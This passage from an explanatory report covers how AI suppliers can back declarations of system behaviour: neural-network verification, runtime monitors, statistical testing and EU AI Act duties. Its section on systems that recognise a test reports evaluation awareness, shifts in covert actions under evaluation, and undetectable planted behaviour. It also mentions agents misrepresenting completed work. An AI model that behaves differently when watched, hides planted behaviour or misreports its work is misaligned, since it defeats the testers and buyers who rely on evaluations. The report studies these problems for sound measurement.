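A declared proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Several verifiers in the competition gave wrong answers, even though the penalty for a wrong answer was 15 times the reward for a right one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one.

The organisers can expose a false alarm by running the network on the claimed counterexample, but they can detect a false "holds" only if somebody else finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while the winner could prove only 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this problem set may not expose unsound verifiers, since its designers had removed most of the problems that had counterexamples. Another entry, SobolBox, reports that a property holds if a search by sampling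 and optimisation finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

The competition's organisers want verifiers to eventually supply a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A buyer could then check the proof behind a declaration without trusting the supplier's verifier.

Because of rounding, a deployed network may return a *y* of 1.0000001 even though a verifier has proved in exact arithmetic that *y* is at most 1. The competition now runs every counterexample in one fixed software environment, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may give different results in other environments. A supplier could leave a margin by proving a limit of 0.99 and declaring a limit of 1.

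### Contracts and the taxiing aircraft

A proof about one network matters to a buyer mainly if it helps make the whole system safe. Engineers connect the proof to the system's safety with contracts, which pair a component's assumptions about its inputs with guarantees about its outputs.

Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the line (*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, 2023), and a controller steers according to the estimate. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues derived what the network must do for such a system to be safe.

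They modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as finite-state machines and left out the camera and the network. They first checked that the aircraft would stay on the taxiway if every estimate were correct, which exposes mistakes in the controller. Then they allowed the estimates to take any value and searched for those that would lead the aircraft off the taxiway.

In a much smaller version, the aircraft can be on the left, in the centre or on the right, and one step further out from either side takes it off the taxiway. The controller steers one step away from the reported side, and goes straight if the report is "centre".

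| Actual position | Report "left" | Report "centre" | Report "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Moves to centre | Stays left | Leaves taxiway |
| Centre | Moves right | Stays in centre | Moves left |
| Right | Leaves taxiway | Stays right | Moves to centre |

The analysis marks the two "leaves taxiway" entries as errors. It also works backwards to mark any earlier position from which the network could no longer prevent an error, but there are none here. The network must therefore never report "right" when the aircraft is on the left, or "left" when it is on the right, while its other mistakes do not take the aircraft off the taxiway.

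Păsăreanu and colleagues call such a requirement the weakest assumption. They prove that the system is safe if and only if its network meets this requirement. The weakest assumption is therefore a good entry for a declaration, because it requires no more accuracy than the aircraft needs.

They did not prove that TaxiNet meets the requirement, and consider such a proof infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody has a mathematical model of the camera and everything that might appear in front of it. Instead, they propose using the requirement as a monitor that checks the network's outputs while the aircraft is moving. This is similar to using ordinary code to check an agent's requests before they take effect.

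However, the monitor may not have access to the aircraft's actual position, since the network is there to estimate it. It then needs a stricter rule that refers only to the network's reports. In the small version, a monitor without the aircraft's starting position has to block even the first "left", because the aircraft might be on the right. If the monitor has the information that the aircraft started in the centre, it can allow one "left" but not two in a row. To gauge how restrictive such monitors would be in practice, Păsăreanu and colleagues used TaxiNet's measured error rates to estimate how often the network would break the rule.

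Other researchers accept a probability instead of a proof. The *Closed-loop Analysis* paper replaces the network with a probabilistic model based on its performance on Boeing's pictures, and estimates how often the whole system will fail. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds separate models for bright and dark conditions, so that poor results at dusk are not obscured by good ones in daylight. These estimates depend on how well Boeing's pictures represent the taxiways where the aircraft will be used.

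### No formula for a pedestrian

Even a perfect verifier could not check the requirement on TaxiNet from pictures alone, because the query would need a formula describing all the pictures in which the aircraft is left of the line, and no one has such a formula.

Developers cannot write "the image shows a pedestrian" as an exact formula over pixels, because a pedestrian can be a child in a yellow coat, a man half hidden by a van, or a few dark pixels at night. They use a learned classifier because they have no such formula. If they had one, they could use it as the detector. They could define "pedestrian" as whatever a second, better classifier recognises, but then a proof would show only that the two classifiers agree.

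This is the main gap in the approach, and faster verifiers will not close it. It also explains why the competition's image problems look so modest. One set requires the classification to stay the same when a camera in a room moves slightly. The disturbance is realistic, but the movement in the examples is about a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner solved 99 of these 100 problems.

Some researchers put a second network in front of the network being verified, which makes the property easy to write. In one set of competition problems, a generator network draws a road scene from a given vehicle distance and four other numbers that vary the surroundings. The network being verified then estimates the distance from the image, and the property is that this estimate should be close to the given distance. The competition's winner solved 20 of the 21 problems and found that the property failed in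 12 of them. A successful proof covers only the scenes that the generator can draw, so somebody still has to show that real roads look like them.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. One argument is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-hard. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because verifying ReLU networks is similarly hard in the worst case, yet the competition's winner solved 94 per cent of the problems set. The lack of a formula for correct behaviour is a more serious obstacle, because without one the verifier has nothing to check.

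### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from single networks to AI systems that act in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable.
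- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee might be a proof that something never happens, or an upper limit on its probability. The world model does not have to be complete. For the maintenance agent's spending limit, it needs little more than a price list and addition. Where possible, the model should be conservative, allowing for more effects than will occur.

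Critics object that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check a computer design for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Such checks can rule out certain design errors but not a short circuit. Critics also doubt that anyone can build adequate world models for the dangers that matter most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a model that predicts what the resulting organism might do in a human body. By comparison, researchers at the University of Illinois in 2022 simulated only 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell.

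These objections are strong against promises of certainty about the physical world, but weaker against a limited guarantee with stated assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) favours using formal verification alongside other methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

Proponents have a good reply to the objection that modern networks are too large to verify, which is to put a verified gatekeeper between the unverified network and the world, much as ordinary code checks the maintenance agent's orders. The gatekeeper lets an action through only if it can prove that the action is acceptable according to the world model. Otherwise, it uses a fallback that engineers have already proved safe.

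The fallback must be safe and must leave the system in a state from which another safe fallback exists. Braking is usually an option for an aircraft on a taxiway, but not for one in the air. The gatekeeper also needs information about the current situation. The purchasing code has the prices and the day's total, but a gatekeeper for the camera would need data on which housings are cracked, and that data would make the classifier unnecessary.

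Another proposal is to turn the network into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, a proponent describes an automated method that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program for the algorithm the network had learned. The researchers then used a verification language to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. If a supplier deploys the program instead of the network, the proof applies to the deployed system. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition also has an exact specification, unlike the task of detecting cracks in a valve housing.

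*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models of their surroundings (world models) that a program can analyse formally. It cites recent research in which the difference between the learned model and a simplified version of it can be measured. A more cautious survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), concludes that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because errors in its observations, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions and persist through updates.

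Even small errors in a world model matter if the agent acts for long enough. Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the model, the probability of a forbidden outcome within *T* steps is at most *δ*. If the model's probabilities for any set of next states are wrong by at most *ε*, the real probability is at most *δ* + *Tε*. With *δ* = 0.1 per cent, *ε* = 0.01 per cent and 1,000 steps, the bound rises from 0.1 to 10.1 per cent. A cautious model that allows for every possible effect avoids this added error, but it may rule out most useful actions. Otherwise, someone must estimate *ε* by comparing the model's predictions with what happens.

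## Declarations supported by testing

When nobody can write a property as a formula, the evidence for it usually comes from testing. Statistics can turn a test result, such as the camera's 4 misses in 2,000 cracked housings, into a claim about future housings, but the conditions this requires are often hard to meet.

### The zero-failure rule

The simplest case is a test without any failures. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester chooses *n* so that a system with this failure rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

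(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3. The tester therefore needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. Angluin's sample sizes for equivalence queries come from the same calculation.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed without a failure | Failures the claim allows at 10 million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
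| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 a day |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 a day |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 a day |
| Below 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 every ten days |

A popular chatbot that gives 10 million responses a day could fail 1,000 times a day without exceeding a failure rate of one in 10,000. At the same rate, the maintenance agent, placing five orders a day, would make one bad order about every five and a half years, which the factory would probably accept.

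In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) apply the rule to samples of 100,000 conversations. A fault with a true rate of about 0.003 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in such a sample.

The 95 per cent confidence level holds only if the supplier runs the test once. A system that fails one time in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000 trials. If the supplier repeats the test up to 20 times and publishes the first clean result, that chance rises to 64 per cent. An honest declaration therefore has to mention any failed attempts.

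The rule can also exclude good systems. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 trials has a tenth of the failure rate the claim allows, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000. A supplier who plans in advance to allow one failure needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

When a test does produce failures, similar reasoning gives an upper limit on the failure rate. For 4 misses in 2,000 trials, the limit is about 0.46 per cent, more than twice the observed rate of 0.2 per cent. A buyer who rejects any camera with a miss rate above 0.5 per cent can therefore accept this one, but only just. The limit holds only if the trials are independent. If the supplier took 40 photographs of each of 50 cracked housings, the test is closer to 50 trials than to 2,000.

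### Very low failure rates

Some software has to be far more reliable than one failure in 10,000. The required failure probability for an aircraft's control system might be one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for that.

Such a system runs for an average of about 10^10 hours, or more than a million years, between failures. With 10,000 copies running at once, the testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. To claim the rate with 95 per cent confidence, they would need about three times as long, 342 years, without a failure.

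Fixing the bugs found during testing doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as developers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate systems gives the rate at which they all fail together only if their errors are independent. If two classifiers each miss one cracked housing in 500 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same housing once in 250,000. But two classifiers trained on similar photographs would probably both miss hairline cracks, and testing the combined rate directly would require 750,000 cracked housings. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to combining separately written programs, arguing that experiments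 cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software do not usually show rigorously that it meets its reliability targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

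Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that receives few inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the aircraft requirement takes 1.3 years instead of a million. They add that slow systems usually need longer per test, and that someone also has to check whether each answer was right.

The maintenance agent partly fits this exception. At 20 seconds a test, 30,000 simulated orders take a week, but if a technician needs two minutes to decide whether each order was justified, reviewing them all takes 1,000 hours. Similarly, a company that serves ten million requests a day could afford to generate 300 million test replies but not to pay people to read them.

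### Inputs that resemble use

A measured failure rate applies to the mixture of inputs in the test. Suppose 100 of the camera's 2,000 cracked housings had hairline cracks, and the classifier missed 3 of these and 1 of the other 1,900. If a new mould raises the share of hairline cracks from 5 to 30 per cent, the expected miss rate rises from 0.2 to about 0.94 per cent. The same classifier would then fail the buyer's requirement.

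Sheahan and Carroll measured how much such a mismatch matters for language models. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply. They used a judge model to grade the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, then compared the resulting rates with those in ChatGPT's private traffic.

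On average, the rates predicted from the old chats were within a factor of about three of the real rates, and 95 per cent were within a factor of 11. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with agents' work, such as misrepresenting what the model had completed, than in the other categories. A chatbot's provider could reasonably publish a rate from public data with a tenfold margin, but the maintenance agent's supplier would need test cases from factories.

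Measured compliance also depends on the form of the test. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), seven language models had to develop ideas while keeping to given constraints. They failed to comply in 33.2 per cent of single-shot runs and in 53.2 per cent of runs that put them under pressure. A tester who sent only single requests would have substantially underestimated how often the models fail under pressure.

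A failure rate means very little against an attacker, because someone who finds one photograph or sentence that makes the system fail can submit it as often as they like.

### Changes after the test

A test result applies only to the version tested, so a supplier that updates the agent's language model every month has to repeat the 1,000 hours of judging each time. This would occupy about six technicians full-time.

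A system can also change without an update. Butler and Finelli's formulas assume that the probability of failure per input stays constant. They explain that if it varies, testers have to start tests from random states typical of each stage of the system's operation, which takes even more testing.

The maintenance agent has this problem because it retains orders and alarms. A supplier who starts all 30,000 tests with an empty log can make a claim only about an agent with an empty log. The supplier could instead start the tests from logs recorded on randomly chosen days. Another option is to clear the agent's memory before each decision, so that conditions in use resemble those in the tests. The agent would then forget that the bearings are already on order.

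### Systems that recognise a test

The tested system must also behave the same way outside the test. Unlike a light sensor, a language model can respond to any signs of a test in its input, such as a supplier called Example Ltd or an alarm log too tidy for a real factory.

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that its rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported a rise from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting only cases in which the model stated its awareness.

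Li and colleagues showed 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use to 12 models, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

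These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked. They do not show whether the model considers the possibility of a test unprompted or acts on it, and they are accurate only if the model answers honestly.

Mentions of tests in a model's reasoning are not a reliable measure of whether it recognises them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus. When the institute asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and version 4.6 identified them 45.5 per cent of the time. Over the same update, unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so a supplier who counted only mentions would have wrongly concluded that the model was recognising tests less often.

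Researchers with access to a model's internal values can look in them for awareness of being tested. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier using those values could separate test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale.

There is some evidence that awareness of being evaluated changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism* describes experiments in which the rate of covert actions changed when researchers inserted or removed reasoning about evaluation in a model's working. In other experiments, the size and direction of the effect differed between models, so a test may make a system look better or worse than it is.

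More trials do not correct this error. If the agent orders carefully in tests and carelessly in the factory, 30 million tests will give the same wrong result as 30,000. More realistic tests should help. Sheahan and Carroll's method starts from real conversations, which they consider less vulnerable to the problem, and a factory can also have technicians check a random sample of the agent's real orders. Deliberate concealment is harder to detect. Cryptographers have shown under standard assumptions that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no feasible black-box testing will find.

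### Models and their developers' specifications

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and Anthropic publishes Claude's Constitution, both long prose documents on how their models should behave. Several studies have tested whether the models follow these normative declarations.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) set the modest standard that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own document when another copy of that model is the judge. They split the documents into separate statements, such as "be rationally optimistic", and had a language model write test prompts for each. They also included rules that Google had published for an earlier system, Sparrow.

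In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) at OpenAI wrote test conversations with help from language models, and researchers reviewed each conversation. In one, a developer instructs the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The model complies with the specification if it writes just one.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 rules from eleven documents, including financial regulations and the two companies' specifications. They kept those that a model could obey or break in a single reply. For each rule, they wrote a direct request, a scenario, a borderline case and a request that applies pressure.

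| Study | Prompts | Judge | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2,360 | The developer's own model | Share judged compliant: Anthropic 0.816, OpenAI 0.759, Google 0.64 |
| Guo and Wolfe | 596 | GPT-5 Thinking | Share judged compliant: GPT-4o 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% |
| Rhodes and Singer | Four for each of 397 rules | Claude Opus 4.5 | Strict rules broken: GPT-4o in 58 of 160 prompts, Claude Haiku in 0 of 88 |

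None of these figures measures how often a model fails in use. For each statement, Ahmed and colleagues chose 20 prompts that had drawn a mix of good and bad replies, so 0.759 does not mean that OpenAI's models break the rules in a quarter of their conversations. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take their absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur.

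The zero-failure rule also applies to Claude Haiku, which had no violations in 88 prompts. Even if those prompts had been independent samples of real requests, the result would show only that violations occur in fewer than about 3.4 per cent of requests. Claude Sonnet broke strict rules in 3 of 87 prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The contrast between GPT-4o and Claude Haiku is less stark than it looks, because each was tested on its own developer's rules. When Rhodes and Singer tested the two Claude models on OpenAI's strict rules, each broke them in about 19 per cent of prompts. The version of GPT-4o was also sixteen months older than the Model Spec it was tested on. Its age explains only part of the result, because GPT-5.5, which came out after the Model Spec, still broke 31.7 per cent of the strict rules in a shorter test, compared with 41.5 per cent for GPT-4o.

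### Models as judges

All three studies use a language model to grade the replies, because human graders would take too long. This model is also a learned component, and its errors affect the declared figure.

Some of these errors come from reading a rule too literally. OpenAI's specification tells models to help prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, the judges marked replies as violations because they explained how to perform CPR, even though this could have saved the person's life. The rule's wording is partly to blame, but someone who saw only the score would conclude that the model fails to prevent harm.

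Rhodes and Singer had models from two other companies regrade part of the same material. GPT-4o's violation rate on strict rules was 35.0 per cent with the original judge and 22.5 and 42.5 per cent with the others. One model's overall compliance score moved by 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the study supports comparisons between models much better than any single percentage. They found no clear sign that the Claude judge favoured Claude models.

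Model judges also sometimes disagree with people. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 Thinking judge's rankings agreed with those of members of the public about 80 per cent of the time.

A judge like this may be good enough to compare models whose scores differ by 20 points, but when failures are rare, its false alarms can far outnumber them. Suppose the agent makes a needless order once in 10,000 cases, and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of good orders. In 30,000 tests there will be about 300 false alarms and about 3 real failures. People then have to review every alarm, though a technician needs only ten hours to check 300 orders.

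Missed failures are more dangerous because nobody reviews them. If the judge catches 80 per cent of failures at random, the supplier needs 3/(0.8*p*) trials, or 37,500 instead of 30,000. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, such as an order that cites an unrelated alarm, no number of trials will reveal it.

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should publish results for every behaviour in their specifications, before and after release. He concedes that a difference between 95 and 98 per cent may mean nothing, and that two developers' figures may not be comparable even for behaviours with the same name. He also warns that pressure to report good figures could lead developers to make rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones. For example, a supplier could improve its score by replacing "must not order maintenance for which the machine data give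 no reason" with "should order responsibly".

### The form of an honest test-based line

A test-based line in a declaration needs at least a rate, a confidence level, a description of the inputs, a version and a date. The camera's figure might then look like this:

```
failure:       accepts a cracked housing
trials:        2000
failures:      4
upper_limit:   0.0046
confidence:    0.95
test_attempts: 1
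inputs:        cracked housings, types A and B, random sample
               from this line, 1-25 September 2026;
               5% hairline cracks
judged_by:     two technicians, by hand
version:       fingerprint of model file and settings
date:          2026-09-28
lapses:        on change of version, or after six months
```

The declaration claims an upper limit of 0.46 per cent, and the observed 0.2 per cent can be calculated from the counts. The buyer's software can recalculate the limit and reject the line after six months, but the buyer has to trust the supplier's statement that there was only one attempt.

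The supplier might declare that the agent placed no needless orders in 3,000 simulated cases, which supports a rate below one in 1,000. The description of the inputs should include the state of the agent's log at the start and any differences between the test system and the real one, such as invented part numbers. If a language model judged the orders, the declaration should give the model's version and its error rates on a sample that people also judged.

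The description of the inputs is most useful when it includes numbers the factory can monitor. If manual inspection finds that the share of hairline cracks has risen from 5 to 30 per cent, a program can mark the camera's figure of 0.46 per cent as out of date, even though the installed model still matches the declared fingerprint.

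## Legal duties, outside checks and the accuracy of published declarations

So far, the packaging line's supplier has decided what to declare and in what form. A law can limit that choice by requiring certain statements, prescribing a format or giving outsiders a right to check. The EU's AI Act does a little of each, but its format requirements apply mostly to documents that contain very little about how a system behaves.

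### Four documents under the AI Act

The Act places most of its duties on companies that provide high-risk AI systems. A system can count as high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications, or because of its role in a product that other EU safety laws cover. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of their role in a product, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

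Article 13 requires instructions for use to come "in an appropriate digital format or otherwise" and to contain "concise, complete, correct and clear" information, according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13*. The instructions must include the accuracy that the provider has tested and the known circumstances that could affect it. A provider of résumé-sorting software therefore has to tell employers how accurate the software was in tests, but can do so in a PDF or, apparently, a printed booklet.

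Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. This includes test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, so the documentation ought to contain the evidence for a declared figure. However, it is for authorities and outside assessors, not for customers. The Omnibus lets smaller companies provide it in a simplified form, which the European Commission must design and outside assessors must accept.

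The European Commission's *Article 47* requires the provider to draw up a "written machine readable, physical or electronically signed EU declaration of conformity", stating that the system meets the Act's requirements. The wording is ambiguous. The provider has to produce a file if "machine readable" applies to every declaration, but a paper copy signed in ink is enough if it is only the first of three alternatives. The article does not specify a file format or a set of fields.

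Some companies do more than the wording requires. In Bauer Group's *Template*, software generates the readable declaration from a JSON file, and staff must edit that file rather than the declaration. Another company could also comply using different field names, but a program written for one company's files could not then read the other's.

*Annex V*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the declaration to give the system's name and type and an "unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable. The other entries, most of which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include a statement that the system conforms to the Act, the standards the provider used, any outside assessor and certificate, and the signatory's name, function and signature. None of these entries describes what the system does with an input.

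The fourth document is an entry in a public EU database. Under Article 71 of the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the registered information "shall" be publicly available but, in weaker wording, "should be easily navigable and machine-readable". The provision on machine-readability applies to the database, which the Commission runs, and not to a file supplied with the product.

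| Document | Main contents | Form the law requires | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Purpose, tested accuracy, known risks | None | Customers |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Design, data, tests | None, with an optional form for smaller companies | Authorities, outside assessors |
| Declaration of conformity (Article 47, Annex V) | Identity, statement of conformity, signature | "Machine readable", with no named format | Authorities, on request |
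| Database entry (Article 71, Annex VIII) | Provider, purpose, market status | "Machine-readable" database | The public, with exceptions |

The documents that describe behaviour can take almost any form, while those that the law describes as "machine-readable" mostly identify the system and its provider. The declaration of conformity links the two kinds because it covers all the main requirements, including the duty to give correct instructions. If the provider publishes a false accuracy figure in the instructions, the declaration, which a named person has signed, is also false. By drawing up the declaration, the provider also assumes legal responsibility for compliance.

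### Dates and gaps

The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 47 is in the fifth section, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 47* still gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. That date makes little practical sense, because the declaration has to state that the system meets requirements that do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so providers will presumably have nothing to declare before then.

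Systems already on sale may be exempt for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, the European Union lets it keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until the design undergoes a "significant" change. It is not obvious what counts as significant for a learned component. A supplier that retrains a classifier on new photographs changes none of its code, but the classifier may then judge hundreds of parts differently.

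The database also has gaps. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, providers must register high-risk systems before selling them, and public bodies must register their own use of them. Entries for biometrics, law enforcement and migration go into a non-public part of the database, and entries for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Providers do not have to register the AI models inside their systems.

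Private catalogues have the opposite gap. Golpayegani and colleagues found that Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, offers structured metadata for models and datasets but not for the demonstration apps that people build with them. A researcher might therefore find the résumé software in the EU database and a language model on Hugging Face, without either entry showing that the software contains the model.

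A provider must also register a system that falls within a listed use but that the provider judges to pose no significant risk. The Omnibus shortened this entry by deleting the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The provider must still document its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it. The public will be able to see which of the Act's exemption conditions the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks its system meets that condition.

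### The packaging line and the machinery rules

These duties probably would not apply to the packaging line. Under the Omnibus, an AI system is not a safety component if it is used solely for the non-safety aspects of quality control, convenience or automation. If the valve housings are for garden taps, the camera falls under this exclusion. If they are for gas cookers, a missed crack could cause a leak, and the Omnibus also counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier would then need a lawyer to determine whether the camera is a safety component.

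Even if it is, the Act's requirements do not apply to the camera directly, because it is part of a machine and the European Union has moved machinery out of their direct scope. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's main requirements, including those on instructions for use. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 47, so the "machine readable" wording may not apply to machinery at all.

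The Machinery Regulation already covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning machines that learn, and lets manufacturers supply instructions digitally. API Evangelist's *EU Machinery Regulation*, a commentary from a website on software interfaces, points out that manufacturers satisfy the law with a technical file that somebody assesses once. The customer's software cannot see the contents of that file. Industrial self-descriptions such as PackML are much more useful to a program than the documents the law requires, and they exist because machine buyers wanted them.

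The maintenance agent orders parts and books technicians, so it is even further from the Act's high-risk categories. The supplier's declaration for both systems would therefore remain voluntary, but the buyer could make it binding by writing it into the purchase contract.

### Information from the model's developer

The résumé software is a better test of the Act, because recruitment is one of the listed high-risk uses. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through such a case with a bank's software and compliance teams. In the scenario, a company builds a hiring system on another company's language model without training the model further. The system extracts facts from résumés and job descriptions, then scores and shortlists the applicants, and a person makes the final decision. The team turned the Act's requirements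 into a checklist of questions for the provider.

The company selling the hiring system, its provider, is responsible for compliance, but the model's developer holds much of the evidence and may treat the details as trade secrets. Even if the model is openly published, the provider can download all of its parameters and still be unable to explain why it ranked one applicant above another. Punzi and colleagues warn that an employer cannot properly supervise a system whose provider does not understand it, and that applicants bear the consequences. They deliberately chose the hardest case and did not measure how many real providers have this problem.

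The Omnibus strengthens the provider's position. A company that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

A separate rule covers a company that turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general office assistant to rank job applicants. The assistant's original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give access for testing. The three industrial AI templates have no field for this information. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough, so a cautious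 legal department would presumably add it.

### Who may check

Products such as medical devices often need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess them. Under the Omnibus, a notified body may assess only the types of AI its designation covers. The designation codes include one for systems that process images and video, one for generative AI, and one for emerging technologies, including "Agentic AI". A body designated to assess image-processing systems might therefore have no authority to assess an agent.

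Many providers will not need a notified body. If a product's safety law lets the manufacturer assess the product itself, the manufacturer may still do so, as long as it follows recognised standards that cover all the Act's main requirements. Among the listed high-risk uses, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, such as face recognition. The résumé software's provider can therefore assess its own product and then sign the declaration of conformity.

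Authorities can check afterwards. National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems when the same corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, with exceptions for some specially supervised sectors. The Office can demand information and inspect premises. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain documentation in a "machine-readable format" through the market surveillance authority.

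The AI Office must also publish its findings of non-compliance and name the parties. Over time, these findings could show how often declarations are wrong, at least among the companies it investigates.

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, requires its own declaration of conformity for products with digital elements. An AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that this declaration covers them. This saves the provider from doing the same assessment twice, but a careless assessment could lead the AI Act's authorities to presume that an insecure system is secure.

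### One claim, from measurement to rerun

An authority or buyer checking a figure needs to distinguish the integrity of the file that contains it from the file's truthfulness. Wasi and colleagues define integrity as meaning that nobody has altered the reported values since signing. Truthfulness means that the values came from a sound evaluation on a representative, unmanipulated test set. A digital signature guarantees integrity but not truthfulness. Wasi and colleagues describe their manifest as a "minimum verifiable baseline rather than a truth oracle".

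The camera's figure of 4 missed housings in 2,000 shows where the two properties part. It reaches the buyer, and perhaps an auditor, in seven steps:

1. The supplier selects 2,000 cracked housings.
2. Two technicians confirm the cracks, and the camera photographs each housing.
3. The classifier judges the photographs, and a program counts 4 that it accepted.
4. An employee enters the result in the declaration, with the fingerprint of the model file.
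5. The supplier signs the declaration with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since.
6. An auditor obtains the photographs, the technicians' judgements and the model file, and repeats the count.
7. The auditor collects new cracked housings from the line and tests the camera on those.

The signature protects everything after step 5, so the check fails if somebody changes the 4 to a 3. The signature is still valid if the supplier invented the 4. The table shows which errors each check can find.

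| Error | Signature check | Rerun on the same photographs | Test on new housings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits the figure after signing | Finds it | Finds it | Only if the change is large |
| The supplier miscounts or invents the figure | Misses it | Finds it | Only if the error is large |
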